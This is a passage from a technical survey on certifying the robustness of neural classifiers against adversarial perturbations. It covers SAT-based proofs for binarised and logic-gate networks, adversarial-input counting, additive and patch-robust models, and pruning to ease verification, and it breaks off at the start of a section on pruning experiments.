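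An adversarial example exists for 835 of the 960 queries, and running the network on that example confirms it. The other 125 need a proof that none exists. The table shows how many of these 125 each solver answered, and how many of those answers its checker confirmed, with a limit of 500 seconds.

| Solver | Input format | Answered | Confirmed by the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaDiCaL | Clauses | 77 | 77 |
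| RoundingSat | Weighted sums | 123 | 67 |
| Yang and colleagues' solver | Native neurons | 125 | 124 |

The new system certified 99% of the robust cases, compared with 62% for the best alternative. RoundingSat also solved nearly all the queries, but its proofs took too long to check.

Running the benchmark through the proof system also exposed a bug in the new solver. When a neuron's output is false, the solver restates the neuron's condition in terms of the opposite literals. But it did not switch the literals in the lists it uses to decide when to update its counts, so it sometimes made wrong inferences. Yang and colleagues say conventional testing would not easily have caught this bug.

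A checked proof covers only the Boolean formula. If the program that translates the network into the formula contains a mistake, the robustness certificate can be wrong even if the proof is valid.

### Counting adversarial inputs

A yes-or-no verifier gives the same answer whether an input's perturbation set contains one adversarial example or millions. Suppose an image has 100 bits and an attacker can flip up to two. The perturbation set contains 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 images. A perturbation picked at random causes an error about 0.1% of the time if five of these images are adversarial, and about half the time if 2,500 are.

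Yang and colleagues argue that we should expect any trained network to have some adversarial inputs, so counting them can be more informative than checking whether any exist. This is convincing for random faults, such as a sensor that occasionally misreads a pixel. It is less convincing for an attacker who can search the perturbation set and needs only one adversarial input. A low count does not certify the input in the sense used for the other architectures.

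With five flips instead of two, the set in the example grows to about 79 million images, and listing them soon becomes impractical. The counter therefore estimates the number of solutions by adding random parity constraints to the formula. Each constraint requires, for example, an even number of the variables in a random set to be true, which removes about half of the remaining solutions. If 60 solutions remain after ten constraints, the estimate is 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440. With the experiments' settings, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% probability, so the true number here would probably lie between about 34,000 and 111,000.

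The certificate lists the solutions that remain and includes a proof that there are no others. It cannot show that the random choices were really random. The table gives results for all 960 queries, with a 5,000-second time limit.

| Counter | Counted | Counted and certified |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses | 663 | 41 |
| Native neurons | 832 | 827 |

This is 86% certified against 4%, but the difference in counting alone is much smaller. Without certificates, the native counter finished 868 queries and the best rival 816. The clause-based certificates were enormous because they had to record the value of every helper variable in every solution. *BDD4BNN* (2021) instead computes exact counts from binary decision diagrams, which represent a Boolean function as a graph. It spends most of its time building the diagrams.

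### Integer programming

Integer programming, which Kim and Luedtke use, is also exact. The solver first lets every 0-or-1 variable in their linear inequalities take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem easy to solve. It then branches on any variables that come out fractional. For binarised networks the first step gives poor bounds, because the inequality linking a neuron to its inputs constrains it only weakly when the neuron is "half on".

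Part of the remedy is to treat neurons that no allowed perturbation can switch as constants. Kim and Luedtke also look for pairs of neurons that restrict each other. For example, if neurons 3 and 7 can never both be on, the solver can add the constraint x₃ + x₇ ≤ 1. This keeps some of the information about shared inputs that a method loses when it treats neurons one at a time. Kim and Luedtke also combine the nine rival classes into one problem instead of solving a separate problem for each.

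The main experiments use nine MNIST networks with ten images each and measure perturbations in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the changes to all pixels. The table covers 445 queries with a limit of one hour. All three versions combine the rival classes. The averages are geometric means.

| Method | Queries solved | Average time | Average number of branching nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic inequalities | 376 | 211.7 s | 9,228 |
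| With fixed neurons | 388 | 40.6 s | 78 |
| With fixed neurons and pairs | 431 | 25.5 s | 7 |

On the largest network, which misclassifies 2.32% of test images, the full method proved robustness up to an average ℓ1 radius of 3.88, compared with 2.17 for the basic inequalities. A radius of 3.88 allows an attacker to turn almost four pixels from black to white. Both methods were applied to the same networks, so the gain comes entirely from stronger proofs.

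The method does less well against ℓ∞ perturbations. On a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons, it raised the average proved radius from 0.026 to 0.032, while EEV settled MNIST queries at a radius of 0.3. EEV's networks were sparse and adversarially trained, so the comparison is stronger evidence of the value of training networks for verification than of a difference between the two kinds of solver.

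### Ising machines

An Ising machine is hardware that searches for a low-energy setting of many linked two-valued variables. To find adversarial examples for a binarised network with one, researchers define an energy that rises whenever the variables contradict the network's calculation, exceed the perturbation limit or leave the prediction unchanged. If an adversarial example exists, a setting with the lowest possible energy describes one.

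Finding the true minimum is hard, so Vadlamani, Singh and colleagues use imperfect solutions in *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026). They take only the perturbation from each low-energy setting, run the network on the perturbed image, and check whether the prediction changes. A setting that gets some of the network's internal values wrong can still contain a perturbation that changes the prediction.

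This method is an attack and not a complete verifier, because an image stays undecided if the method finds no counterexample. In simulations, it found adversarial examples in all six test problems, with 53 to 1,510 successes per problem. Simulated annealing, a standard search method run on an ordinary processor, also succeeded on all six and had more successes than this method on four.

The networks had only one hidden layer, with at most seven neurons. They distinguished two classes of MNIST digits with accuracies of 16%, 70% and 56%, and the attacker could flip 16, 32 or 256 bits, depending on the network. Breaking such networks is weak evidence that the method would work on useful ones. Vadlamani and colleagues estimate that the hardware would be 178 times faster than the processor and use 1,538 times less power, but they projected these figures from an earlier chip.

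### How hard verification is in the worst case

All exact methods are slow on some networks. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a binarised network produces a given output. A problem is NP-complete if its proposed solutions are quick to check and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be efficiently translated into it.

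The proof builds a network that evaluates an arbitrary Boolean formula, with +1 for true and −1 for false. A neuron that outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2 gives −1 only if all three inputs are −1, so it computes "or". A neuron that adds m inputs, subtracts m − 1 and outputs the sign of the result gives +1 only if all the inputs are +1, so it computes "and". Negation needs only a weight of −1, so these neurons can represent any list of clauses. A fast method for finding an input that produces a given output would therefore also solve SAT quickly.

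Goyal and Dutta then consider occlusion, where a rectangle covers part of the image. If each covered pixel can be set independently, deciding whether some rectangle changes the prediction is still NP-complete. Their proof uses a rectangle that covers the whole image and lets each pixel represent one Boolean variable, so it does not show that the problem is hard for small patches of fixed size.

The problem becomes much easier if all covered pixels must have the same colour c. For a fixed position of the rectangle, the sum in each first-layer neuron has the form mc + q, where m and q are constants. As c increases, the neuron can switch at most once, at c = −q/m. In an example from Goyal and Dutta, two neurons have the sums 2c + 2 and 2c + 3, so they switch at c = −1 and c = −1.5, which leaves three intervals of colours. Within each interval the first layer's output is constant, so the network's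 output is too, and testing one colour per interval is enough.

The amount of work is therefore polynomial in the size of the image and the network. With 200 neurons in the first layer, 201 colours suffice for each position. A 5 × 5 patch has 576 possible positions on an MNIST image, so a complete check takes at most 115,776 runs of the network. The theorem matters most when colours can take any real value, because with the usual 256 brightness levels a program could try every colour in 147,456 runs.

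Nobody has proved that NP-complete problems require exponential time. Whether they can be solved in polynomial time is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how long a particular network takes to verify. EEV needed only a fraction of a second per image because training had made its networks sparse and their neurons predictable.

### Learning a circuit of logic gates

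Logic-gate networks go further than binarised ones by replacing the weighted sums with a circuit. Each node takes two bits from the previous layer and applies one of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, such as "and", "or" or "exclusive or". The connections are set at random and then fixed, and training only determines which gate each node uses.

Gradient-based training needs functions that change smoothly, so during training the bits become numbers between 0 and 1 and each gate becomes a formula. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* (2026) lists such formulas for all 16 gates. For inputs a and b, "and" becomes ab, "or" becomes a + b − ab, and "exclusive or" becomes a + b − 2ab. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, these give 0.18, 0.92 and 0.74. A node outputs a weighted average of the outputs of all its candidate gates, and training adjusts the weights. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on these three gates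 and zero on the rest, the node would output 0.384. After training, each node keeps only its highest-weighted gate, in this case "and".

A trained logic-gate network is already a Boolean circuit, so translating it for a SAT solver is easy. The gate z = a AND b needs three clauses: (NOT z OR a), (NOT z OR b) and (z OR NOT a OR NOT b). No two-input gate needs more than four clauses, whereas a binarised neuron can need thousands.

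Counting is needed only at the output, where each class has its own group of bits and the network predicts the class with the most ones. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) encodes this comparison with a sorting network, a fixed circuit that moves the ones in each group to the front. After sorting, the tenth bit is one exactly when the group has at least ten ones.

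### Global robustness

The certificates for the other architectures cover one input at a time, whereas Kresse and colleagues verify global robustness, a property of the whole network. A network is globally robust if, for every pair of sufficiently similar inputs, it assigns both the same class whenever its confidence on the first is above a threshold κ. Confidence is the fraction of the output bits equal to 1 that belong to the winning class, so 30 ones for the winner and 10 for its rival give 0.75.

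Without the confidence threshold, the property would be nearly useless. Any classifier that uses a numerical feature must change its answer at some point, and two similar inputs on either side of that point would violate the property. The threshold exempts inputs near that point if the network has low confidence there.

The inputs are table rows with numerical and categorical features. Each numerical feature is encoded as a sequence of bits that switch on one after another as the value passes a series of cut-offs. Two inputs are similar if each numerical feature differs by at most ε of these bits and all categories match. The formula used for the proof contains two copies of the network, one for each input. It is satisfied by any pair of similar inputs that the network assigns to different classes, with a confident answer for the first. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the guarantee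 holds for every possible input. When the network is used, checking the confidence of an answer replaces a separate proof for each input.

The same formula can test fairness by requiring that a confident prediction stay the same for two people whose data differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as gender or ethnicity.

Kresse and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets, using five random seeds for each size. For each network, they searched for the lowest safe κ for up to eight hours. The table's last column refers to fairness with respect to gender and ethnicity.

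| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes | Searches finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 | 2 | Mostly only up to 100 gates per layer |
| Adult | 46,033 | 7 | 2 | All |
| Law School | 21,982 | 9 | 2 | All |
| COMPAS | 60,798 | 8 | 3 | All |
| Adult, five income classes | 195,665 | 7 | 5 | All |

German Credit has the fewest records but the most features, and the number of records does not affect the proof. For gender, verification finished in time for only one of its networks with 150 gates per layer and for none of the larger ones. On the Adult data, enlarging the output layer from 150 to 300 gates made verification much slower, because the confidence can then take more values, while enlarging the earlier layers had little effect. Accuracy was 83.4% with the larger output layer and 82.6% when only the earlier layers were enlarged.

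A fast search does not always give a useful result. On the two-class Adult data, when numerical features could differ by four or five bits, no input reached the confidence threshold that the search returned, so the guarantee was true but covered no inputs. Kresse and colleagues checked for this problem, and for the fairness guarantees they confirmed that some input did reach each threshold.

The experiments do not show that logic gates make a classifier more robust, because Kresse and colleagues did not run the same tests on ordinary networks. The speed advantage is also uncertain, since they left out a direct comparison with the closest earlier method for ordinary networks after failing to reproduce its published runtimes. Their networks were about as accurate as those in the earlier work, or more accurate, except for the smaller ones on COMPAS. The networks had at most 900 gates and were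 not tested on images, so the study gives little evidence of how the approach would scale.

### Truth-table networks for images

A truth-table network can have more complicated nodes than two-input gates, but each node still receives a limited number of bits. *LogicNets* (2020) explains that this limit matters because a neuron with X input bits has only 2^X possible inputs, so a program can try them all and record the outputs in a table. The table describes the neuron exactly, however complicated its internal arithmetic. A table for six input bits has 64 rows, but one for 100 bits would be too large to build.

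In *Truth Table Net*, Benamira, Peyrin and colleagues apply this idea to image classifiers. Their network uses small filters, as a convolutional network does, but each filter can be converted into a truth table and then into a Boolean formula. The filters can have real-valued weights because the verifier uses only the finished table. The resulting formulas are more compact than those for binarised networks, so general-purpose SAT solvers can handle them.

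An early version of the design had higher certified accuracy than the binarised networks of the time, with comparable computation time. Its weights are less restricted, so part of that gain may come from a better classifier rather than easier proofs. The binarised networks were also a weak baseline, since interval bounds on real-valued networks had already certified more CIFAR-10 images than EEV did.

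## Additive networks

An ordinary network mixes all its inputs in the first layer, so a verifier has to consider their perturbations together. An additive network keeps the inputs separate for longer. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each feature, and the model adds up the outputs. Agarwal and colleagues introduced these models in 2021 for tabular data such as medical records, mainly because a user can plot each feature's contribution as a curve. This structure also makes robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations much easier to prove. A second kind of additive network classifies images by adding up scores from small windows, which makes it possible to certify robustness to stickers and other local changes.

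### A certificate that separates by feature

For two classes, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, write the score as

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where β₀ is a bias and each fᵢ is a network with one input. The model predicts one class if the score is at least 0 and the other if it is negative. Suppose the first class is correct, so that the score serves as the margin. Under an ℓ∞ perturbation, feature i can take any value from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, whatever the other features do. The worst margin is therefore

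β₀ + min f₁ + min f₂ + … + min fₙ,

where each minimum covers only that feature's own interval.

This value is exact because no term can fall below its own minimum, and an attacker can reach all the minima at once by moving every feature to its worst value. If a model has two feature terms with minima of 0.3 and −0.1 and a bias of 0.1, the worst margin is 0.3 and the input is certified. With a bias of −0.3, the worst margin is −0.1, and the two worst feature values together form an adversarial example.

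Interval bounds become loose in an ordinary network because its neurons share inputs. No two terms of an additive model share an input, so the sum of the terms' minima is the exact minimum of the model's output. Any looseness must come from the bounds on the one-input networks that compute the terms.

With more than two classes, each class has its own sum, and the margin between the correct class and a rival is also additive. For each feature, the verifier must minimise the difference between the two classes' terms rather than bound each term separately. Suppose a feature between 0.4 and 0.6 contributes x to the correct class and 0.8x to a rival. The difference is 0.2x, which is at least 0.08. Subtracting the rival term's maximum from the correct term's minimum would instead give 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08.

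### Finding each minimum

If a feature has only a few possible values, a program can find the term's minimum by trying them all. If the term is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, the minimum lies at the end of a piece or where the slope is zero, and a formula gives both. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is a chain of straight segments, so its minimum lies at a corner or at an end of the interval. But the number of segments can double with each layer, so a network with 20 layers could have about a million segments.

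Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that this difference matters in the worst case. They study whether fixing some features determines the prediction whatever values the others take, which also requires the minimum of the term for each unfixed feature. For splines and for features with few values, checking this takes polynomial time. For neural additive models with continuous inputs, the problem is coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a Boolean formula has no solution. Splitting the problem by feature therefore still requires verifying neural networks, but these are usually very small.

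In their 2026 paper, Bassan and colleagues find the minima by bisection, using α,β-CROWN as the verifier. The program starts with rough lower and upper bounds on a term's minimum, and the verifier checks whether the term stays above their midpoint throughout its interval. If it does, the midpoint becomes the new lower bound; otherwise, it becomes the new upper bound. With starting bounds of −0.4 and 0.4, ten queries narrow the gap to less than 0.001. The program can process all the features in parallel. A robustness certificate needs only the lower bounds, so the search could stop as soon as their sum plus the bias is positive.

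### When features share a budget

Under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 limit, moving one feature further leaves less room to move the others, so the features may not all be able to reach their worst values at once. Suppose the margin is 1.0 and each of three features lowers it on crossing a threshold. The first feature must change by 0.6 to cross and lowers the margin by 0.5. The other two must each change by 0.5 and lower it by 0.4 each. With a total ℓ1 limit of 1.0, the attacker does best to move the second and third features, which leaves a margin of 0.2. In the ℓ∞ calculation with ε = 1.0, all three features cross their thresholds, which gives a margin of −0.3. This is a valid lower bound for the ℓ1 attack, but it is too loose to certify the input.

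Choosing which thresholds to cross is a form of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees* (2020) uses this connection to prove that exact verification is NP-complete for sums of decision stumps under any ℓp norm with finite, positive p. It also gives a faster, incomplete verifier based on dynamic programming. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) considers sums of larger trees that test the same feature only at widely separated thresholds. Verification remains NP-hard, but a knapsack algorithm is fast when the numbers need only limited precision.

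A limit on the number of changed features is simpler to handle for a purely additive model. If an attacker can change any k features, the worst-case margin is the original margin minus the k largest drops that changing individual features can cause.

### Interaction terms

A purely additive model cannot represent some classes that depend on how features combine. Suppose the score for two yes-or-no features should be positive exactly when they are equal, so positive at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and negative at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first two scores have the same sum as the last two, because each sum contains f₁(0), f₁(1), f₂(0) and f₂(1) once and the bias twice. But the first sum must be positive and the second negative, so no choice of f₁ and f₂ works.

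The usual remedy is to add terms that depend on two or more features, but these terms can share inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) gives an example in which only x₂ can vary. One term is −2 when x₂ = 0 and 3 when x₂ = 1, while the other is 3 when x₂ = 0 and −2 when x₂ = 1. The separate minima add up to −4, although the true sum is 1 in both cases. The sum of minima is therefore only a lower bound, and it can be loose for the same reason as interval bounds. Exact minimisation becomes hard in general, because pairwise terms can express any quadratic function, and minimising one over a box is NP-hard.

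The separable calculation still works if few terms overlap. Refaeli and colleagues merge terms that share features, directly or through other terms, into groups. For example, terms on the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (4, 5) form the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. No feature belongs to two groups, so adding the groups' minima gives the exact overall minimum, although each group's minimum must be found over several features at once.

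On nine tabular datasets, models with small feature groups were at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate than models with a term for every pair of features, and on three of them they were more accurate. On Bike Sharing, which records bicycle rentals, allowing terms with four features instead of two raised reported accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. The maximum group size also rose from four features to six, and the search for explanations became much harder to complete.

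### Explanations and robustness certificates

Both 2026 papers use these minima mainly to prove that explanations are sufficient, which is a different guarantee from robustness. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if, while they keep their values, changing the other features by up to ε cannot alter the prediction. A robustness certificate holds no feature fixed, so it corresponds to an empty sufficient explanation. If the smallest sufficient explanation contains any features, the prediction is not robust at radius ε.

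Suppose the margin is 0.9 and the perturbation can reduce the terms of four features by 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The worst margin is 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, so the input is not robust. Fixing the feature with the largest drop limits the total reduction to 0.8, so this one feature is a sufficient explanation. A search that frees features in an unlucky order could instead fix the second and third features. These also limit the reduction to 0.8, and neither can be freed, but the explanation is twice as long as necessary. Sorting the features by their drops avoids this, so the smallest explanation is comparatively easy to find for an additive model.

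On the Breast Cancer dataset, the sorted search of Bassan and colleagues found explanations with 4.0 features on average in 36 seconds, while a standard fixed-order search returned 16.6 features in 635 seconds. On HELOC, a dataset of credit applications, the sorted search again gave shorter explanations (5.6 features against 15.6) but took longer (318 seconds against 146). Replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples took about seven seconds on HELOC, but only 25% of the resulting explanations were sufficient. Bassan and colleagues attribute such failures to extreme values that fall between samples. Another likely cause is that some queries vary many features at once, and 1,000 samples cover very few of the combinations.

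Interaction terms make the smallest explanation much harder to find. Refaeli and colleagues prove that, even if each term involves at most a fixed number of features, the problem can be as hard as for general networks, where the known methods need exponentially many verifier queries in the worst case. This difficulty is also avoided when the groups of features are small.

Explanation sizes give some indirect evidence about robustness. For the small-group models at ε = 0.1, the average explanation on Breast Cancer contained 1.6% of the features. The dataset has 30 features, so a single feature is 3.3% of them. At least half of the explanations must therefore have been empty, which means the corresponding predictions were robust. On German Credit the average was 31.3%, which suggests that few predictions were robust. These figures do not measure certified accuracy, because a robust prediction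 can still be wrong.

### Training for certified robustness

None of these three papers trains neural additive models for certified robustness. The closest evidence comes from boosted decision stumps, which are additive but not neural. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) derived the separable ℓ∞ certificate for them. The stumps that test the same feature add up to a step function, so finding its minimum requires checking only one value per step. Sorting the thresholds takes most of the computation. Because the exact worst-case margin is so quick to compute, training can minimise the exact worst-case loss, adding one stump at a time.

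The table shows standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy for two-class problems. The trees have a depth of four, so each can combine several features. An exact solver computes their certified accuracy.

| Data and ε | Ordinary stumps | Robust stumps | Robust trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer, 0.3 | 97.1% / 1.5% | 94.9% / 89.1% | 99.3% / 93.4% |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 75.3% / 45.5% | 72.7% / 68.2% | 72.7% / 64.3% |
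| MNIST 2 and 6, 0.3 | 98.3% / 0.1% | 97.0% / 90.8% | 99.3% / 96.2% |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 97.6% / 0.0% | 94.3% / 89.2% | 96.4% / 92.0% |
| Speed limits 30 and 70, 8/255 | 88.7% / 46.3% | 87.1% / 72.4% | 86.2% / 79.1% |

The ordinary stumps are as easy to verify as the robust ones, but on three of these datasets they have almost no robustness to prove. The additive structure makes robustness easy to measure, but it is the training that produces it. Andriushchenko and Hein illustrate this with their trees for the digits 2 and 6. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are completely black or white. Ordinary trees often split close to 0 or 1, while the robust trees place nearly all their thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, where changing a black or white pixel by 0.3 cannot move it across them.

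Robust trees had higher certified accuracy than robust stumps on seven of the paper's eight two-class datasets, which suggests that additivity lowers certified accuracy. Adding up each tree's minimum gives only a lower bound on the margin, because trees share features, but after robust training the bound was nearly exact. For the digits 2 and 6, it certified 95.9% of images and the exact solver certified 96.2%. With ordinary trees, the bound certified 0% and the exact solver 10.4%.

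Two-class problems are easier than the usual image benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, robust trees reached 41.5% standard accuracy and 25.3% certified accuracy, below the 32.04% that Gowal and colleagues had certified for a convolutional network trained with interval bounds.

### Image classifiers built from small windows

Additive image classifiers use terms that each depend on a small window, because a single pixel gives little information about what an image shows. Their certificates usually concern adversarial patches, where the attacker chooses one small region and can change its pixels arbitrarily but cannot change the rest of the image. A printed sticker on a road sign is a physical example.

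*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) shows why ordinary networks are vulnerable to adversarial patches. The final features of a ResNet-50 each depend on a region of up to 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the usual input image, so a patch can influence most of them. The patch also produces extremely large values for the wrong class, which dominate when the network averages its features. A patch covering 3% of the pixels made the network misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet images. A robust design therefore needs features that each depend on a small region, so that a patch affects few of them, and a limit on each feature's contribution.

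Suppose each window gives every class a score between 0 and 1, and the totals are 60 for the correct class and 35 for its closest rival. A patch that touches 9 windows can remove at most 9 points from the correct class and add at most 9 to the rival. At worst the totals become 51 and 44, so the image is certified. A patch that touches 13 windows could make them 47 and 48, so the proof fails. In general, certification requires the difference between the original totals to exceed twice the number of windows touched.

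The number of windows a patch can touch depends on the window size. If a patch is p pixels wide and the windows are r pixels wide and s pixels apart, the patch touches at most (p + r − 1)/s windows in each direction, rounded up. On CIFAR-10, a patch 5 pixels wide touches at most 11 × 11 = 121 of 1,024 windows when the windows are 7 pixels wide and one pixel apart. With windows 13 pixels wide, the maximum is 289.

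This certificate is not exact, unlike the one for neural additive models. Neighbouring windows share pixels, so there may be no single patch that gives all of them their worst scores. The rule also offers no useful protection against ℓ∞ perturbations, which can affect every window at once.

### Tighter patch certificates

The simple rule assumes that every window under the patch originally gave the correct class 1 and the rival 0. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) uses the actual scores instead. Suppose the 13 windows in the example originally contributed 8 points to the correct class and 3 to the rival, while the other windows contribute 52 and 32. At worst, the attacker can set each of the 13 windows to 0 for the correct class and 1 for the rival. The correct class still wins by 52 to 45, so the image is certified for that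 patch position. The program must repeat the check for every position. On ImageNet, this better proof raised certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9% for the same network.

For each class, PatchGuard finds the block of windows with the highest total score, deletes it and compares the remaining totals. The block is as large as the area a patch can affect. If an attacker raises the rival's scores under the patch far enough, that area becomes the rival's highest block and PatchGuard deletes it. The rival's remaining total therefore cannot exceed the 32 points it has outside the patch. The correct class can lose its points under the patch and also its best remaining block. If that block is worth 10 points, the correct class has 42 points in the worst case, against the rival's 32. This method requires non-negative scores but no upper limit on them. However, it assumes a single patch. According to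 *DetectorGuard* (2021), limiting each window's score copes better with several patches.

The table shows standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 patches measure 5 by 5 pixels, and the ImageNet patches cover 2% of the image. BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 with small windows.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 47.8% / 30.8% | too slow |
| Clipped BagNet | 84.2% / 9.3% | 49.5% / 7.1% |
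| De-randomised smoothing | 83.9% / 56.2% | 44.4% / 14.0% |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 83.9% / 47.3% | 54.6% / 26.0% |
| PatchGuard with strips | 84.6% / 57.7% | 43.6% / 15.7% |
| BagCert | 86% / 60% | certified 22.9% |

The interval method, the first certified defence against patches, comes from *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* by Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020). Clipped BagNet squeezes each window's score into the range from −1 to 1 and applies a rule like the one in the example. PatchGuard certifies far more images with the same kind of network, but Xiang and colleagues also trained their network for provable robustness, so the masking does not account for the whole gain. In Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert, each window gives each class a score of 0 or 1, and training directly rewards a large difference between the class totals.

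De-randomised smoothing runs a network separately on many small parts of the image and takes a majority vote. The version in the table and the second PatchGuard model both use vertical strips, so their results depend on the patch's shape. Metzen and Yatsura found that a patch 24 pixels wide and one pixel high, with almost the same area as the square patch, reduced the strip method's certified accuracy nearly to zero. BagCert stayed at 40% or more for every shape they tested. Smoothing with square blocks avoids the problem, but it took 788 seconds to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 43 for BagCert.

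These designs make the classifier more robust as well as easier to verify. The attack on the ordinary ResNet-50 left at most 0.1% of ImageNet images correctly classified, while PatchGuard with BagNet certified 19.7% against patches of the same size. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 0.9% and 83.0%.

### The cost of small windows

Adding up window scores discards most information about how distant parts of an image relate. Without any defence, BagNet's standard accuracy on ImageNet is 56.5%, almost 20 points below ResNet-50's 76.1%. The gap is 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 but only 3.7 on ImageNette. The defences reduce accuracy only a little further. PatchGuard lowers BagNet's accuracy by at most about 2.4 points in these tests.

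Larger windows recover some accuracy, but a patch then touches more of them. With PatchGuard on ImageNette and patches covering 2% of the image, windows 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide gave standard accuracies of 91.8%, 95.0% and 96.3%. Certified accuracy was highest for the middle size, at 86.7%, compared with 82.8% for the smallest and 86.0% for the largest.

Later work avoids this trade-off without changing the classifier's architecture. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) masks different parts of the image and checks whether the classifier's predictions agree. It works with any image classifier, so a patch certificate no longer requires an additive network. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) builds on PatchCleanser by improving how the classifier is trained.

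## Pruning and verified accuracy: the 2022 experiments

Binarised and additive networks restrict the architecture before training begins, whereas pruning starts from an ordinary network and removes the weights or channels that contribute least. Engineers developed pruning to save memory and computation, but it can also make verification easier. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues deleted small weights to speed up exact proofs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) reported success for some combinations of pruning method and verifier.

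In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of pruned networks with that of the original dense networks. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, pruning raised certified accuracy by up to 8.2 percentage points after certified training and by up to 24.5 points after adversarial training. The gain after certified training seems to reflect a more robust network, though the dense baseline was weak. The gain after adversarial training comes mainly from the pruned networks being easier to verify.

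### How removing weights helps the verifier

Interval bound propagation computes a neuron's radius by summing the incoming radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Setting a weight to zero removes a nonnegative term from this sum, so with the same incoming radii no interval gets wider. The next layer then receives narrower intervals, and the effect compounds with depth. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) measured this in networks embedded in optimisation problems and found that average interval widths fell steadily as sparsity rose. When training also included a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero, the widths fell by up to ten orders of magnitude at 60% sparsity.

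The neuron z = x₁ − x₂ + 0.05 from the earlier example has the interval [−0.05, 0.35] around the input (0.5, 0.4) at ε = 0.1, so it is unstable. Pruning its second weight leaves z = x₁ + 0.05. This reduces the radius from 0.2 to 0.1 and moves the centre from 0.15 to 0.55, so the new interval is [0.45, 0.65] and the neuron is stable.

Shifting the centre can also make a stable neuron unstable. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 has the interval [0.2, 0.6] around the same input and is stable. Without its second weight, its interval is [−0.1, 0.1], which is half as wide but contains zero, so the neuron is unstable. Pruning therefore reliably narrows intervals but only tends to reduce the number of unstable neurons.

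With fewer unstable neurons, a verifier also has fewer loose linear bounds and fewer case splits. Making ten neurons stable divides the worst-case number of cases by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, according to a formula in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025).

Neither mechanism makes the network more robust by itself. Pruning and the retraining that follows both change the function the network computes, so the new function may be more or less robust than the old one.

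### Choosing what to remove

Iterative magnitude pruning is the simplest method in the study. It repeats four steps:

1. Train the network.
2. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to the values they had before training.
4. Train the smaller network from there.

Li and colleagues pruned individual weights only in the convolutional layers. They ran 16 rounds, each of which kept 80% of the remaining prunable weights, so about 3% (0.8¹⁶) were left at the end.

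Network slimming removes whole channels. A channel is the set of values that one convolutional filter produces across the image. Many networks normalise these values before the ReLU, a step known as batch normalisation:

y = γ × (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β.

Here x is the filter's output, and γ and β are trainable numbers for each channel. If γ is close to zero, the channel passes on almost no information about the image. Network slimming penalises the absolute value of γ during training and then deletes the channels where it is smallest. Deleting a channel makes the network narrower, so ordinary hardware runs it faster, whereas scattered zeros in a weight matrix often save no time.

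Both methods can make neurons stable, but only as a side effect. Xiao and colleagues had earlier designed a penalty that targets instability directly. For each neuron, let l and u be lower and upper bounds on the ReLU's input across the perturbation set. Their product is negative exactly when the neuron is unstable. The penalty is

−tanh(1 + l·u),

where tanh is a smooth function that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. For the example neuron, l·u = −0.05 × 0.35 = −0.0175 and the penalty is −0.75. After pruning, l·u = 0.45 × 0.65 = 0.29 and the penalty is −0.86. The lower value rewards stability.

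Li and colleagues found that pruned deep networks needed batch normalisation to train well, and that the older penalty interfered with it. Training can shrink both bounds simply by shrinking γ, which weakens the channel for every other purpose too. Their version is

−tanh(1 + l·u/γ²).

Dividing by γ² undoes the scaling by γ and makes the penalty stricter for less important channels. With γ = 1, the example neuron's penalty is still −0.75, but with γ = 0.1 it rises to +0.64. The researchers also prevent the penalty from changing γ during training. The training loss includes the penalty multiplied by 0.01, and magnitude pruning then removes the smallest weights as before.

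### The experiments

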